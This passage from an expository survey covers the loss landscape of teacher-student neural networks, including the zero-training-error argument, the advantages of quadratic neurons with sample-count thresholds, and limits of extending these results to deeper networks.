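Σᵢ eᵢ h(xᵢ) = 0,

where eᵢ is the error on sample i. If the n vectors h(xᵢ) are linearly independent, which requires at least n hidden neurons, the only solution is zero error on every sample. Every such critical point is therefore a global minimum of the training loss.

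The condition can fail when each ReLU neuron has an adjustable offset, because every neuron can then output zero on every sample. Small changes to the weights leave the outputs at zero, so the network is at a flat false minimum, however wide it is.

The argument also works for random labels, so zero training loss does not show that the student has learned the teacher's function. For example, suppose the teacher has one neuron that squares its input, so that the label is x₁², and there are two samples, (1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label 1. For any c between 0 and 1, a student that outputs (1 − c)x₁² + cx₂² fits both samples exactly. But on the input (0, 1), the teacher outputs 0 and the student outputs c. The student fits a third sample, (1, 0) with label 1, only if c = 0.

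If the number of neurons stays fixed while n grows, the independence condition eventually fails, and the empirical risk gains any strict false minima that the population risk has.

### Quadratic neurons

Neurons that square their input have a better population landscape than ReLU neurons. According to *On the Impact of Overparameterization* (2023), gradient descent with very small steps on networks of squaring neurons always converges to a global minimum of the population risk. If the student is at least as wide as the teacher, this minimum recovers the teacher.

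The student's output is xᵀAx, where A = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ. If the student has at least d neurons, the problem is equivalent to a convex one in A, as in matrix recovery with the largest useful number of columns. With exact labels, every local minimum therefore has zero training loss for any finite sample size n, and the only remaining question is whether the data determine A uniquely.

A teacher with k neurons corresponds to a matrix A with dk − k(k − 1)/2 free numbers. With fewer samples than that, other teachers of the same width generally fit equally well. With d(d + 1)/2 samples in general position, linear equations determine A. For d = 100 and k = 10, the fit therefore becomes unique at between 955 and 5,050 samples. In *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020) determined how the probability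 that there are no spurious minima depends on n, d and k. False minima of the training loss cannot occur at these widths, so a spurious minimum must be a perfect fit that differs from the teacher. The paper also shows that, under the same conditions, gradient descent converges and gives a small error on new data.

Sharper results exist when k is proportional to d and n to d². *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) gives the lowest test error any method can achieve, which is zero for exact labels above a specific value of n/d². The calculation was not rigorous, but *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing* (2025) proves such predictions for noisy labels. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) derives the error of a trained student and the corresponding thresholds in the same regime. Its simulations, some with gradient descent, agree with the theory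 even at moderate sizes. It assumes the student's width exceeds d, which removes the non-convex restriction on the rank of A and therefore the false minima. Its thresholds therefore concern recovery of the teacher.

### Deeper networks

The argument from linearly independent hidden outputs also applies to deep networks, because it depends only on the last hidden layer and the output weights. But that layer needs at least as many neurons as there are samples, and the conclusion is only about the training error.

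The teacher–student results do not extend directly to deep networks. They rely on the exact formula for the average product of two neurons' outputs, which requires Gaussian inputs. The inputs to a second hidden layer are the first layer's outputs, which are not Gaussian. Zimmermann and colleagues know of no counterpart to the formula for deeper networks and leave open how skip connections affect the landscape of those networks. Other results for networks with skip connections show only that local minima are at least as good as the best linear predictor.

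Ge and colleagues cite a proof that deep linear networks have no false minima, but some saddles are not strict, so gradient descent can get stuck at them.

Real labels also do not come from a teacher of known width. In the ReLU experiments with 17 teacher neurons, one or two extra student neurons greatly changed the success rate, but for a real dataset nobody knows how many neurons would count as extra.
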